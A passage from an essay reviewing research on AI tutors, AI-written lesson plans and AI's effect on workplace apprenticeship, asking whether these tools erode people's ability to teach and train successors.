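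In Tennessee, however, teachers had been doing some of the work. The comparison sessions were a mixture of maths software and small-group teaching, and four of the 18 schools used no software in them. If schools like those four adopted Khanmigo, a teacher who had been explaining maths to four to eight pupils would mostly supervise them at their screens instead. A daily session of 25 to 40 minutes adds up to 75 to 120 hours over a 180-day school year. Some teachers would presumably keep explaining things during the session, but nobody recorded how many did.

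The role of the human helper in the reading trial changed even more. In one of the two districts that Robinson and colleagues studied, the helpers were middle school pupils whom the schools had chosen for doing well in English. Helping a younger child sound out a word would have given them practice in teaching, but they were not supposed to do that. The AI gave all the reading instruction, while the helpers chatted with the children, kept them motivated and dealt with technical problems.

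They may have missed a chance to learn, because people who tutor often get better at the subject. In 1982, Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik pooled studies of school tutoring programmes and found that tutors' own achievement rose by about a third of a standard deviation, not far below the gain for the pupils they tutored. Rod Roscoe and Michelene Chi reviewed later work in 2007 and found that tutors learn most when explaining forces them to rethink what they know, but that many just recite it. The five-step argument depends on whether tutoring makes people better at teaching. These studies provide much less evidence about that, because they measured how well tutors knew the subject, though practice probably does help.

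Tutoring is also a way into teaching. Deans for Impact, a US non-profit, supports training programmes in which future teachers work as tutors before they have their own class. A trainee can then concentrate on why one child is confused without having to keep 29 others busy. This route is at risk only if schools stop using human tutors, and at present many tutoring programmes struggle to find enough tutors. Surveying new teachers every few years about whether they had tutored first would show whether fewer people were entering teaching this way.

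### AI that coaches the tutor

AI can also support a human tutor during a session, without talking to the pupil. Tutor CoPilot suggests what a tutor could say next in an online chat with a pupil. A trial of the tool involved about 900 tutors and 1,800 pupils, according to Scaffold's *AI Tutoring and the Efficacy Question* (2026). National Student Support Accelerator's *AI Tutoring is Not a Monolith* (2026) reports that pupils whose tutors had the tool were four percentage points more likely to master the topic of the lesson, and nine points more likely if their tutor had a low rating.

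That report, from a Stanford centre that studies tutoring, ranks kinds of tutoring by how much a person is involved and how good the evidence is. It describes human tutoring with AI support as potentially more effective than ordinary human tutoring, and the effectiveness of AI alone as unknown. Education Week's summary of it, SCALE Initiative's *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, likewise concludes that the strongest results so far come from tools built for human tutors.

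The large gain among weaker tutors could mean that they were learning to tutor, or that they were relying on the suggestions, as Turkish pupils relied on GPT Base, which also raised scores while they had it. To find out, researchers would have to switch the tool off after a few months and compare those tutors with others who had never used it, as Bastani and colleagues did with pupils.

The closest thing to evidence on this is interviews with five of the 17 supervisors in the LearnLM and Eedi trial. Three said they had improved as tutors. One had started asking pupils why they chose an answer instead of working out their misconceptions herself. Another compared reading the AI's drafts to watching a colleague teach, and came to feel disappointed whenever a session arrived without them. All five had at least six years' teaching experience, so they could tell a good draft from a bad one. A beginner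 would have less experience to judge by and might approve many drafts without learning to write them.

If experienced tutors can pick up good questions by reading an AI's messages, pupils may be able to as well. Someone who has spent years with a patient AI tutor has seen thousands of well-chosen hints, and might use the same approach with a younger sibling. This is a reason to doubt that people taught by AI would have no idea how to teach, but it is only a possibility. Researchers could test it cheaply by asking pupils to teach someone else a topic that some had learned from an AI tutor and others from a person.

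### More skilled people, less practice

AI tutors could increase the number of people who have a skill while reducing the share of them who can teach it. Suppose that 1,000 people in a region can do algebra and 10% of them can teach it, which makes 100 potential teachers. If AI tutors raise the number who can do algebra to 1,200 and the share stays the same, the region has 120 potential teachers. If the share drops to 8%, it has 96. More generally, if the number of skilled people grows by a fraction g, the number of potential teachers falls when the share who can teach drops by more than g/(1 + g) of its original value, which is a sixth in this example. These figures are invented, and no trial has measured the share who can teach.

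Henrich's model is less favourable to AI tutors. Because skill in that model depends on the logarithm of the number of people who learn from one another, adding a fifth more people improves the change in skill per generation by only 0.18β. In the earlier example, where β was 1 and the easy skill had α = 5, the benefit would disappear if worse teaching raised α to 5.2. The evidence for the model is weak, but the model is a reason not to assume that more learners would make up for worse teaching.

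### What teachers do that AI tutors don't

A different objection to AI tutors is that they replace only part of what teachers do. Punya Mishra argues this in *What do teachers do that AI tutors cannot?* (2026), published by Education International, a global federation of teachers' unions. Mishra thinks people are enthusiastic about AI tutors because they see teaching as delivering information, so a faster and more patient machine seems an obvious improvement. His counterexample is Mrs. Sehgal, his fourth-grade science teacher in New Delhi. She noticed his interest in science and told his mother, and he began to see himself as someone who could become a scientist.

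Advocates of AI tutoring accept much of this. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, told Chalkbeat that Khanmigo had been a "non-event" for most students and that the Tennessee results showed how much motivation matters. But he rejects the conclusion that AI tutoring has failed. In *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, he argues that the disappointing results belong to the first version, which waited for pupils to ask for help, and that the new one prompts them to explain their thinking. Mark Angel, the chief executive of Amira, also defends AI tutoring. He said in a statement to The 74 that many independent teams have found positive results for Amira.

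There is a little evidence on whether a redesign would work. In January 2026, during the Tennessee trial, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils messaged it. The fuller redesign came after the trial ended. In a separate experiment by Oreopoulos and colleagues, a chatbot appeared automatically and pupils could move on only after answering correctly. A week later, these pupils did slightly better than the comparison group on a test without AI, though the estimate is imprecise.

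Khan also argues that AI "multiplies teacher capacity". A teacher with 30 pupils can't sit beside each one to catch every mistake, so Khanmigo gives immediate feedback, and the teacher has more time to encourage a discouraged pupil or work with a small group. This could be good for the pupils, and it leaves room for teachers like Mrs. Sehgal. It is riskier for people's ability to teach, because teachers learn how pupils misunderstand a subject partly by catching their mistakes. Khan Academy's dashboard can show a teacher which pupils are stuck on fractions. A teacher who had to manage without it would need to work out why they were stuck, with much less practice at doing so.

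## AI-written lessons and the skill of teachers who use them

AI tools also take over work that teachers do outside lessons. Teachers can ask a chatbot for a worksheet even if their school has never bought an AI tutor, and most teachers in some countries now use AI in similar ways. In early 2026, 88% of primary and 82% of secondary teachers in New Zealand used AI for their work, according to *Ready or not* (2026), a survey-based review by ERO, the government agency that inspects the country's schools.

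### What preparing a lesson involves

Suppose a teacher is preparing a lesson on comparing decimals without any help. There are at least five things to do:

1. Choose the goal. By the end, pupils should be able to say which of two decimals is larger.
2. Foresee misunderstandings. Many pupils read the digits after the point as a whole number, so they think 0.35 is larger than 0.8 because 35 is larger than 8.
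3. Order the material. Pupils might place tenths on a number line before they meet decimals of different lengths.
4. Write exercises. The pair 0.35 and 0.8 exposes the mistake. The pair 0.75 and 0.4 doesn't, because a pupil with the wrong rule still gets it right.
5. Judge the results. The teacher works out from the answers who still follows the wrong rule, and decides what to teach next.

AI tools can attempt all five, but teachers mostly use them to write materials. Of the New Zealand teachers who use AI, 79% make teaching resources with it, 65% plan lessons and 44% design assessments, but only 22% use it for marking and feedback. Learning First's *New data shows school systems need to act on student AI use* (2026) reports that three in four teachers and school leaders surveyed in New South Wales had used AI in their jobs. About three-quarters of those users, or a little over half of everyone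 surveyed, had made curriculum resources with it.

Such figures probably understate how much teachers delegate, because writing an exercise includes deciding which misunderstandings it should expose. A teacher who asks for twenty pairs of decimals leaves the AI to decide whether any of them will reveal a pupil's mistake. Some evidence suggests that AI makes such decisions unprompted. In *Decoding Instructional Dialogue*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025) analysed over 140,000 messages between schoolteachers and an AI planning tool. Critical thinking and inquiry featured in 42% of conversations when they counted only the teachers' requests, and in 68% when they also counted the AI's replies. The AI was adding reasoning prompts and sequences of questions that the teachers hadn't requested. Liu and colleagues see this as a benefit, and it may well help pupils, but the teachers didn't have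 to think of the questions themselves.

### Pedagogical content knowledge

In 1986 the educational psychologist Lee Shulman introduced the term "pedagogical content knowledge" for knowing how learners misunderstand a subject and how to explain it to them. An accountant knows that 0.8 is larger than 0.35, but a teacher also has to know that some pupils will disagree, why they will, and which example is likely to change their minds. When someone can do a job but can't teach it, this knowledge is a large part of what they lack.

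In a 2013 study, Philip Sadler and colleagues tested whether American middle school science teachers could predict their pupils' mistakes. The teachers took the same multiple-choice test as their pupils, and for each question they also picked the wrong answer they expected to be most popular. On questions with one very popular wrong answer, pupils learned more from teachers who could identify it than from teachers who knew only the right answer.

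Shulman thought that teachers acquire much of this knowledge in a cycle. They turn an idea into examples and explanations that suit a particular class, teach it, look at what happened and end up understanding the idea differently. Planning matters in this account because it requires the teacher to make predictions. A teacher who puts 0.35 and 0.8 on a worksheet expects a certain mistake and finds out in the lesson whether pupils make it. With an AI's worksheet, the teacher sees the same answers but may not know why that pair was there. In *Efficient ≠ Good*, the psychologist Kirschner argues similarly that teachers come to understand their content and their pupils by choosing examples and anticipating misconceptions, and that outsourcing the preparation therefore also removes this thinking.

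Teachers could also learn most of this from marking and from answering questions in class, which they still do when AI writes the worksheet. A good AI plan might warn a beginner about the whole-number mistake in the first week, when it could otherwise take a year or two of puzzling answers to notice it. The disagreement is largely about whether reading somebody else's prediction teaches as much as making one. Memory experiments since the 1970s have found that people remember words they produced themselves better than words they read. This suggests that teachers learn more by making their own predictions, though remembering a list of words is very different from planning a lesson.

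### The Turkish trial

The best evidence so far on what happens when teachers get an AI planning tool comes from *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a draft that Sungu, Lira and Duckworth released in June 2026. Alp Sungu also worked on the GPT Tutor trial. The new experiment ran for ten weeks in spring 2025 at a chain of private schools in Turkey, and the final analysis covered 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils in 14 middle and high schools.

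The researchers randomised 85 subject departments instead of individual teachers because teachers in the same department often share materials. One group of departments carried on as usual, another received a tool built on GPT-4o, and a third received the tool and weekly emails about how much they were using it. The tool was better suited to the job than a plain chatbot. *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, a blog post about the trial, reports that it drew on official curriculum materials and had presets for planning, exams, feedback and pupils' misconceptions. Teachers also had an hour of training.

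Pupils whose teachers had the tool reported less intrinsic motivation, by 0.11 standard deviations. They rated their courses as less enjoyable, less interesting and less important, and the decline was larger where the teacher had already used AI heavily. Their average results in external exams didn't change.

The effect differed between weaker and stronger teachers. The researchers classed teachers as weaker if their pupils had been getting lower marks than their colleagues' pupils in the same department. Access to the tool lowered achievement among weaker teachers' pupils by 0.13 standard deviations and confidence by 0.18. Pupils of stronger teachers showed no reliable harm and may have gained slightly.

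The way teachers used the tool may explain this. In its records, about two thirds of conversations were requests for materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams, while 16% were about topics such as misconceptions, feedback or adapting work to different pupils. Teachers sent two messages in the median conversation. Sungu told Barshay (2026), in *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*, that stronger teachers may treat the AI's output as a first draft while weaker ones use it as it is. He also suspects that teachers lose their personal voice when they teach from generated material, and that pupils find the lessons duller.

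Both explanations are guesses, because the researchers didn't observe any lessons or examine the materials. A teacher could have rewritten a worksheet thoroughly after copying it out of the tool. Teachers in the control group could use any other AI, which makes the comparison less clear, so Sungu thinks the trial may understate the risk, according to FutureEd. Many exam scores were close to the maximum, which makes differences harder to detect, and the researchers measured motivation only at the end.

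A bigger limitation is that teachers had the tool throughout the trial and were never asked to plan a lesson without it, so the trial can't show whether delegation reduced their own ability to teach. Their skill may not have changed at all in ten weeks, and the pupils' lower scores could simply reflect worse worksheets. The result among weaker teachers fits the idea that AI was doing their planning for them. People who stop planning presumably get worse at it eventually, but the trial didn't test this.

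Teachers who had used AI little before the trial became more optimistic about its effect on learning, while those who had used it a lot became more pessimistic. Sungu and colleagues suggest that people are impressed at first and notice the drawbacks later. If so, some teachers may cut back on AI without being told to.

### Trials in which pupils gained

Two other experiments gave teachers more to do and had better results. Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales (2026), in *Complementing Teachers*, report early findings from state schools in poor areas of Bogotá, where maths teachers received an AI planning platform called ShaIA. Before ShaIA writes a plan, the teacher describes the class, picks 10 to 15 factors that affect these pupils' learning from a list of 35, and chooses a way to address each. Training consisted of an opening session, three workshops, four school visits and three webinars,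 whereas training in Turkey lasted an hour.

After about three months, maths scores were roughly 0.2 standard deviations higher in schools with ShaIA, or 0.4 by a different method that relies on very few schools. These are preliminary figures from 29 schools that the researchers didn't choose at random, and some schools' refusals had disrupted the original random assignment. Even if the gain is real, it might come from the training, which taught teachers to adapt lessons to different pupils and could have helped without any AI.

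*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, including Sungu, 2026) reports a much larger trial that asked lecturers to design AI tools for their own courses. The tools included tutors that ask questions before explaining anything, simulated clients for students to interview, and practice exams. The trial covered 55 classes and 7,200 students, and classes started using the tools either immediately or a term later. Scores in exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59).

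A lecturer who designs an AI tutor has to decide what it should ask a student who is stuck. This takes pedagogical content knowledge and may add to it. Four of the 25 lecturers the researchers interviewed mentioned reading the chat logs to learn what students found difficult. But one said fewer students now came to office hours, where a lecturer can learn the same thing. Li and colleagues measured what students learned, so it is unknown whether the lecturers became better teachers.

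The Turkish, Colombian and American results are consistent with the idea that AI does no harm as long as teachers make the decisions, but they do not establish it. The trials also differed in subject, pupils' age, training and what the AI was for, and none varied only the teacher's share of the decisions.

### Saving time and thinking less

Teachers mostly turn to AI to save time, and an early English trial found that it does. Roy, Poet and colleagues (2024) ran the ten-week trial, reported in *ChatGPT in lesson preparation*, for the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds education research. It involved 259 science teachers in 68 schools in the summer term of 2024. Teachers with ChatGPT and a short guide spent 56.2 minutes a week on preparation, while those told to avoid generative AI spent 81.5. A panel of experts who didn't know which group the materials came from saw no difference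 in quality. The trial would be hard to repeat now because it required one group to avoid generative AI altogether.

The saving of 25.3 minutes a week adds up to about 16 hours over a 38-week school year. How much teaching practice was lost depends on how teachers would have spent those hours. Deciding what pupils will get wrong about cells probably teaches a teacher something about pupils, but searching for a diagram of a cell or fixing a worksheet's layout doesn't. The trial recorded the time saved without separating these two kinds of work, and it didn't test pupils or the teachers' own ability to plan.

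A teacher can try to delegate only the work of producing materials. *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, written by a former Spanish teacher, gives the hypothetical example of AI-made cartoons in which the characters use only words the class has learned, so that nobody stumbles on an unfamiliar word for "brown". The teacher would still decide which words to practise and what pupils should do with the cartoon. But the writer doubts that the average teacher will use AI this carefully, because doing so takes a good knowledge of lesson design.

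Experts disagree about how good AI's lessons are. Ben Jensen, who wrote the Learning First report with Emily Pearson, told Quarry, in *‘Get AI out of schools’*, that plans from general-purpose tools like ChatGPT are mostly "pretty low quality". The English panel saw no such problem. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (2025) describes a small experiment in which 24 pupils who learned from ChatGPT's plans gained 23 points on a test, while 15 who learned from teachers' plans gained 21. Pearson and Jensen accept in their report that AI can help if it is purpose-built for education, designed with experts and properly tested. The Turkish tool met at least the first condition.

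Better AI lessons would be good for pupils, but they wouldn't remove the worry about teachers' skill and might increase it. Teachers get some practice from checking and repairing a poor plan, but they have little reason to look closely at one that nearly always works.

Irfan Ahmed, a dean at Sohar University in Oman, and colleagues interviewed 23 high school teachers in the UAE, Egypt, Bahrain, the UK and the US who regularly use AI in their teaching. Ahmed reports in *When AI teaches, what happens to teaching?* that the teachers welcomed its speed but said they were thinking less about planning, sequencing and diagnosis. One no longer looked for gaps in pupils' knowledge because a dashboard showed them. Another said, "I don't feel tired anymore — but I don't feel like I'm growing either." Many doubted their own judgement when they disagreed with the software.

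A few teachers had found ways to keep thinking. One showed pupils the software's ratings of them and asked why they thought it had given those ratings, which let the teacher practise diagnosis even though the software was designed to do it. Interviews with 23 AI users can show that such experiences occur, but not how common they are. A teacher who feels less challenged also hasn't necessarily become less able, since experienced teachers who don't use AI stop feeling challenged by lessons they have taught many times.

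### The older dispute over scripted lessons

Teachers have long taught from other people's plans. In the 1980s the American education scholar Michael Apple argued that packaged curricula were deskilling them. The packages set out the goals, the materials, the teacher's actions and the tests, so publishers planned the lessons and teachers carried them out. Apple was applying Harry Braverman's account of factory work, in which managers take over the thinking and workers only execute the plans. He argued that teachers would lose the skills they no longer needed and become better at managing a classroom instead. He supported this mainly with theory and observations of schools, and didn't test whether teachers who used the packages got worse at planning.

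The evidence in favour of ready-made lessons comes mostly from pupils' test scores. In a 2018 paper, Kirabo Jackson and Alexey Makarin found that giving middle school maths teachers in Virginia free access to well-designed online lessons, along with support for using them, raised pupils' scores by about 0.09 standard deviations. Weaker teachers benefited most. Much stricter scripts can work too. In Kenya, teachers at the private Bridge schools read detailed lesson guides from a tablet. Guthrie Gray-Lobe and colleagues found in 2022 that pupils who won scholarships to these schools were 0.81 standard deviations ahead after two years of primary school. The chain also standardised its management, so the lessons may not explain the whole gain.

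Both sides could be right, because pupils can learn more even as their teacher loses the ability to plan. Jackson and Makarin think weaker teachers did better because they used the lessons in place of their own efforts. Weaker teachers in Turkey seem to have done the same with AI, but their pupils did worse. The quality of the material may be one reason for the difference. Specialists wrote the Virginia lessons, while a typical Turkish worksheet came from a two-message conversation with AI.

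Scripted lessons also differ from AI-written ones in requiring people who know how to plan. Even if every teacher in a country read from a script, the scriptwriters would have pedagogical content knowledge, and the country could ask them to train others. Some AI tools still rely on such people's work. Aila, an AI planner for English schools, bases its lessons on similar ones in Oak National Academy's library, which subject specialists wrote. As long as Oak keeps employing specialists to write new lessons, England has a reserve of planners, though a much smaller one than its whole teaching workforce.

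Teachers can also learn from ready-made lessons. In 1996 Deborah Ball and David Cohen proposed that curriculum materials explain the reasoning behind them, including what pupils are likely to say and what their answers would mean. An AI planner could easily add a note that 0.35 and 0.8 are on the worksheet to identify pupils who think 0.35 is larger because 35 is larger than 8. It could also ask the teacher to guess the likely mistake before revealing it, which would keep the teacher practising prediction but take up some of the time that teachers hoped to save.

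### Teachers who start out with AI

Teachers with twenty years' experience have planned thousands of lessons and could lose some of that skill by relying on AI (deskilling), but a trainee who has AI write every plan may never develop it (never-skilling). ERO found that neither how much teachers used AI nor the kinds of task they used it for varied with years of teaching, so new teachers don't seem to be using it less. Training courses usually make students write far more detailed plans than working teachers do, because the writing is meant to be practice, but a chatbot can now produce a detailed plan in seconds.

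Research on trainees has so far focused on how AI helps them. *GenAITEd Ghana* (2026), a paper about an AI assistant for teacher education, summarises studies in which trainees and working teachers planned faster and had more ideas with the AI tool MagicSchool. Several experiments found that people produced better plans and learned more about teaching with technology when a course combined AI with group planning and clear rules. Without that structure, the benefits could fade in later rounds. A music education study found that teachers had trouble telling AI plans from human ones but still rated the human ones higher.

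Researchers have measured how long preparation takes, how good the materials look, how pupils do while their teachers have AI, and how some teachers feel about it. No one yet seems to have measured how well teachers plan without AI after several years of planning with it, or how well trainees plan if they have never done it alone. The gap for trainees is more serious because they will mentor later recruits, and whatever they failed to learn would add to what is usually lost when one person passes a skill on to another.

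A training college could start inexpensively with Sadler's method, asking its final-year students to predict pupils' most common wrong answers to a set of questions. It could then ask them to prepare a lesson on paper, and compare those who had relied on AI with those who had mostly planned alone. Randomly assigning new students to the two ways of planning would be better still. Some of the AI users might predict the mistakes well but struggle to build a lesson around them. These students would have learned about pupils from reading AI's plans, and the college would need to teach them only how to plan.

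## AI and the training of juniors by experts at work

Trainee teachers learn part of their job from mentors in schools. Lawyers, surgeons, accountants and programmers depend even more on senior colleagues, who teach them while doing the work themselves. These colleagues provide a large part of human teaching capacity, although statistics on teachers don't include them. They usually take on juniors because they need help with routine work, and AI is starting to do much of it.

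### The bargain of apprenticeship

Matt Beane's *Why the Expert-Novice Bond Matters in the Age of Intelligent Technology* describes Menelaos, a twelve-year-old apprentice to a master sculptor in Athens in 507 BC. Menelaos fetches timber, hauls blocks of marble around the workshop and cleans up after everyone at the end of the day. These chores give the sculptor cheap labour and let Menelaos watch how a sculptor works.

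The same bargain exists in modern firms. Suppose a hypothetical junior accountant does work worth $60,000 a year, earns $40,000 and takes up $15,000 worth of a senior accountant's time. The firm gains $5,000 and the junior learns the trade. If AI then does half of the junior's work for almost nothing, the other half is worth $30,000, and the firm loses $25,000 a year if the junior's salary and the senior's time stay the same. The junior would have to accept a salary of $10,000 to restore the firm's $5,000 gain. If AI left only $10,000 worth of work, the junior would have to pay the firm $10,000 a year.

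Few juniors could afford to pay experts to train them. They would struggle to borrow the money because a bank can't repossess what someone has learned, and outsiders can't easily check how much tacit knowledge an expert has passed on. Firms are reluctant to pay for the training because a competitor can hire the junior away afterwards. The economist Luis Garicano argues in *The AI Becker problem*, published by Silicon Continent, that firms used to accept this risk because juniors did valuable work in the meantime. If AI does the routine work, juniors can no longer bill 2,000 hours a year to cover their own training.

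Beane's *Shadow Learning* (2019) describes a version of this problem in hospitals before AI was involved, comparing how trainee surgeons learned open and robotic surgery. Beane spent two years observing at five sites and did interviews at 13 leading US teaching hospitals. In open surgery, the surgeon needed another pair of hands, so trainees helped from the start and gradually did more. In robotic surgery, the surgeon controlled the instruments from a console and could do most of the operation alone, so trainees mostly watched.

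Only a minority of trainees became competent with the robot, and they did so by bending the rules. They specialised in robotic surgery early at the expense of their general training, rehearsed with simulators and videos, and operated with less supervision than hospital policy required. The trainees learned less simply because the surgeons no longer needed their help, even though the robots didn't operate by themselves. The hospitals had kept their trainees, so counting trainee posts would not have revealed the decline in learning.

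### One expert and one apprentice

Garicano and Rayo (2025), in *Training in the Age of AI*, model the bargain mathematically with one expert and one apprentice. The apprentice has no money and can't credibly promise to pay later, so the expert stretches out the training to get as much cheap work as possible before the apprentice knows enough to leave.

Luis Rayo explains in Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) that AI changes the bargain between experts and apprentices in two ways. It raises the minimum skill apprentices need to be useful, because they must be able to do something that AI can't do alone. It may also increase how much a fully trained person can produce. Rayo calls these effects "a race between the two".

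The outcome depends on the ratio of what a fully trained person produces with AI to what AI produces alone. If the ratio is above the constant e (about 2.718), apprenticeship is certain to be at least as profitable as before AI. Another version of the paper, subtitled *A Theory of Career Viability*, compares the trained person with a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI.

Suppose that AI alone can do legal work worth $60,000 a year and a trained lawyer using it produces $240,000. The ratio of the lawyer's output to the AI's is 4, high enough that training is guaranteed to continue. If AI improves until it can do $120,000 worth alone, and the lawyer's output rises to $300,000, the ratio drops to 2.5 and training is no longer guaranteed, even though the lawyer produces more. Apprenticeship may still survive below the threshold, but training gets shorter, the expert has less knowledge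 to sell, and further advances in AI could end it.

Rayo suggests that apprentices could agree to work for lower pay for a long time after training, or that governments could offer grants and loans. He would prefer universities to teach general principles so well that graduates can already do more than AI when they start work. This would move the early part of training from firms to universities, which would need enough good teachers, and the five-step argument predicts a shortage of them.

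### Ide's model of who learns from whom

Garicano and Rayo's model shows when an expert will train someone. The economist Enrique Ide studies a whole economy, in which AI can also change which experts the juniors learn from. The model in Ide (2026), *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, works as follows:

1. Everyone lives for two periods, first as a junior and then as an expert. Every generation is the same size.
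2. An expert's project consists of N routine tasks. Machines do I of them and juniors do the rest, so an expert with a project hires N − I juniors. This number is the expert's training span, and Ide assumes that it is greater than one.
3. Juniors become exactly as skilled as the expert they work for.
4. Juniors accept lower wages to work for better experts, but wages can't fall below zero.
5. There are as many experts as juniors, and each working expert hires more than one junior. The least skilled experts therefore get no juniors, and their skills die out with them.

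Each generation is better than the last because several juniors copy each of the best experts and nobody copies the worst. In the long run, output grows in each generation by a factor of

(N − I)^θ

where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger when exceptionally skilled experts are more common. With a training span of 1.7 and θ = 0.5, output grows by 30% per generation.

Suppose there are 60 experts and 60 juniors, and each working expert needs three juniors. The best 20 experts train all the juniors. If AI takes over a third of the juniors' tasks, each expert needs only two. The best 20 experts then train 40 juniors, and the other 20 juniors go to the experts ranked 21st to 30th, who previously had none. All 60 juniors still have jobs, but a third of them learn from worse experts and will become worse experts as a result.

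Juniors would like to keep their places with the best experts, and some would pay for them if they could borrow freely. But their wages there are already zero, so they can't offer to work for less. An expert who replaces a junior with a machine therefore ignores part of the training's value to later generations. Ide notes that a wage of zero can stand for very long hours at low effective pay, as in medical residencies.

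Automation also makes production more efficient straight away. If it extends to Δ more tasks, output k generations later, compared with what it would have been otherwise, is

(m/h)^Δ × (1 − Δ/(N − I))^−(1 − θ) × (1 − Δ/(N − I))^(θk)

Here m and h are the productivity of machines and juniors at a task. The part before the first multiplication sign is the gain from using better machines. The middle part is the gain from experts who previously had no juniors and can now run projects. The last part is the loss from worse training, and this loss grows with every generation.

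In Ide's illustration, machines are twice as productive as juniors, and automating another 0.5 tasks reduces the training span from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately rises by 68%, but growth falls from 30% to about 10% per generation. If output without the change starts at 100, the two paths are:

| Generations after the change | Output without it | Output with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 168 |
| 1 | 130 | 184 |
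| 2 | 170 | 202 |
| 3 | 222 | 221 |
| 4 | 289 | 242 |

Ide's discount factor implies that a generation lasts about ten years, so people would be better off for nearly thirty years and worse off after that. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much future output counts. If each year's output counts for 4% less than the previous year's, the change lowers the total value of present and future output by about 17%, ignoring the cost of the machines. If it counts for 5% less, the total rises by 7%.

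In this illustration, skill keeps growing with automation, only more slowly, because juniors copy their experts perfectly. If each junior instead reaches only 80% of the expert's skill, as in the earlier example of rebuilding from a few trainers, both growth factors are a fifth smaller. Skill then grows by 4% per generation without automation but declines by 12% with it. A profession that only just makes up for the skill lost in copying could therefore start to decline after a fairly modest change in who trains whom.

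A smaller training span would at least give more experts some practice at teaching. With a span of 1.7, the best 59% of experts have juniors, and with a span of 1.2, 83% do. But the newcomers would know less, and each expert who teaches would have fewer juniors to practise on. Ide's model doesn't include the benefit of practice because it treats teaching as an automatic result of working together.

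### When automation speeds up learning

Automation can also help the best experts train more people. If a lawyer needs two juniors per case instead of three, but has time to run two cases at once instead of one, she trains four juniors instead of three. In the version of Ide's model that allows this, growth depends on the total number of juniors an expert supervises. In this example, the total rises only if the lawyer can run more than one and a half times as many cases as before.

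That may be difficult, since somebody also has to check the AI's work. If the supervision time for a case is the sum of the time for each task, the total number of juniors always falls, because the lawyer now spends part of her day supervising machines. The total can rise only if automation saves much more time than this, for example by making the whole case easier to manage.

Ide finds two other favourable cases. New technology may create tasks that need juniors, which increases the training span. Automation can also remove work that teaches nothing, such as copying figures from one form to another, without making training worse. Menelaos could have learned just as much if somebody else had fetched the timber, as long as the sculptor still wanted him in the workshop.

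There is little direct evidence yet that AI is moving juniors to worse mentors. Ide cites press reports of graduates taking jobs at smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them. The better evidence comes from other shocks to the job market. Paul Oyer found in 2006 that new economists who graduated when academic jobs were scarce started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterwards.

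### Are firms hiring fewer juniors?

Employers seem to be hiring fewer young people in the occupations where AI can do the most work. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses US payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, up from a gap of 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and the decline among young workers comes mainly from reduced hiring.

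Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, used the online résumés of 65 million US workers to compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. They counted a firm as adopting AI if it had advertised for someone to build AI into its work. In the May 2026 version, junior employment at adopting firms fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, while senior employment continued its earlier upward trend. Tasks that AI can do also became less common in adopting firms' advertisements for juniors, as one would expect if apprentices were losing bargaining power.

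The decline began soon after ChatGPT's release, when AI could do much less than it can now. Hosseini and Lichtinger think firms may have stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If those firms were too optimistic about AI, the decline could be temporary.

AI may not be the main cause either. Iscenko and Millet (2026) point out that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that these occupations had boomed during the pandemic and by late 2022 were back to their 2018–2019 position relative to others. These occupations have since fallen another 17 percentage points. Their February 2026 note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, also argues that higher interest rates do not explain well a drop concentrated among beginners.

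Education is harder to rule out. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations falls from 18 to 9 percentage points. The smaller figure is the better estimate if something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, but the larger one is better if AI hurts graduates because it can supply the knowledge they gained at university.

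Remote work is another possible explanation for weak junior hiring. Axios' *The career ladder's disappearing rung* (2026) reports that, in hiring data from four countries, the link between AI and weak junior hiring largely disappears once researchers account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find the link in their payroll data. CIO Dive reports that New York Fed researchers found a large company was willing to teach juniors when they could sit near colleagues, but avoided hiring them otherwise.

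Other data are mixed. The US Census Bureau working paper *You're (not) Hired* finds fewer early-career hires in AI-exposed industries across most of the economy. In the Dallas Fed study *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (2026), Tyler Atkinson and Shane Yamco also find a decline in employment, but only among younger workers and mostly because fewer of them move into work from outside the labour force. But in a large national survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers in 2024 was only 2.2 percentage points, with an interval that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) attributes the largest part of young workers' difficulties to a general fall in job openings.

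Fewer young people are starting in these occupations, but it is uncertain how much of the decline AI caused. The supply of future experts depends less on the cause than on whether the decline lasts. If each expert used to train three successors over a career, a drop of 19% leaves 2.4, still more than enough to replace the expert. If each trained only one, the number of experts would fall by 19% per generation and by almost half after three generations. When firms hire fewer juniors, senior staff also have fewer people to teach, but none of these studies measured how much time seniors spend on teaching.

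### What juniors learn when AI does the work

Juniors who do get jobs may learn less from them if they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python code library that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group did not complete the tasks significantly faster.

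The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone. Finding errors is especially important for teaching, because a senior programmer who can't see why code fails can't explain it to a junior.

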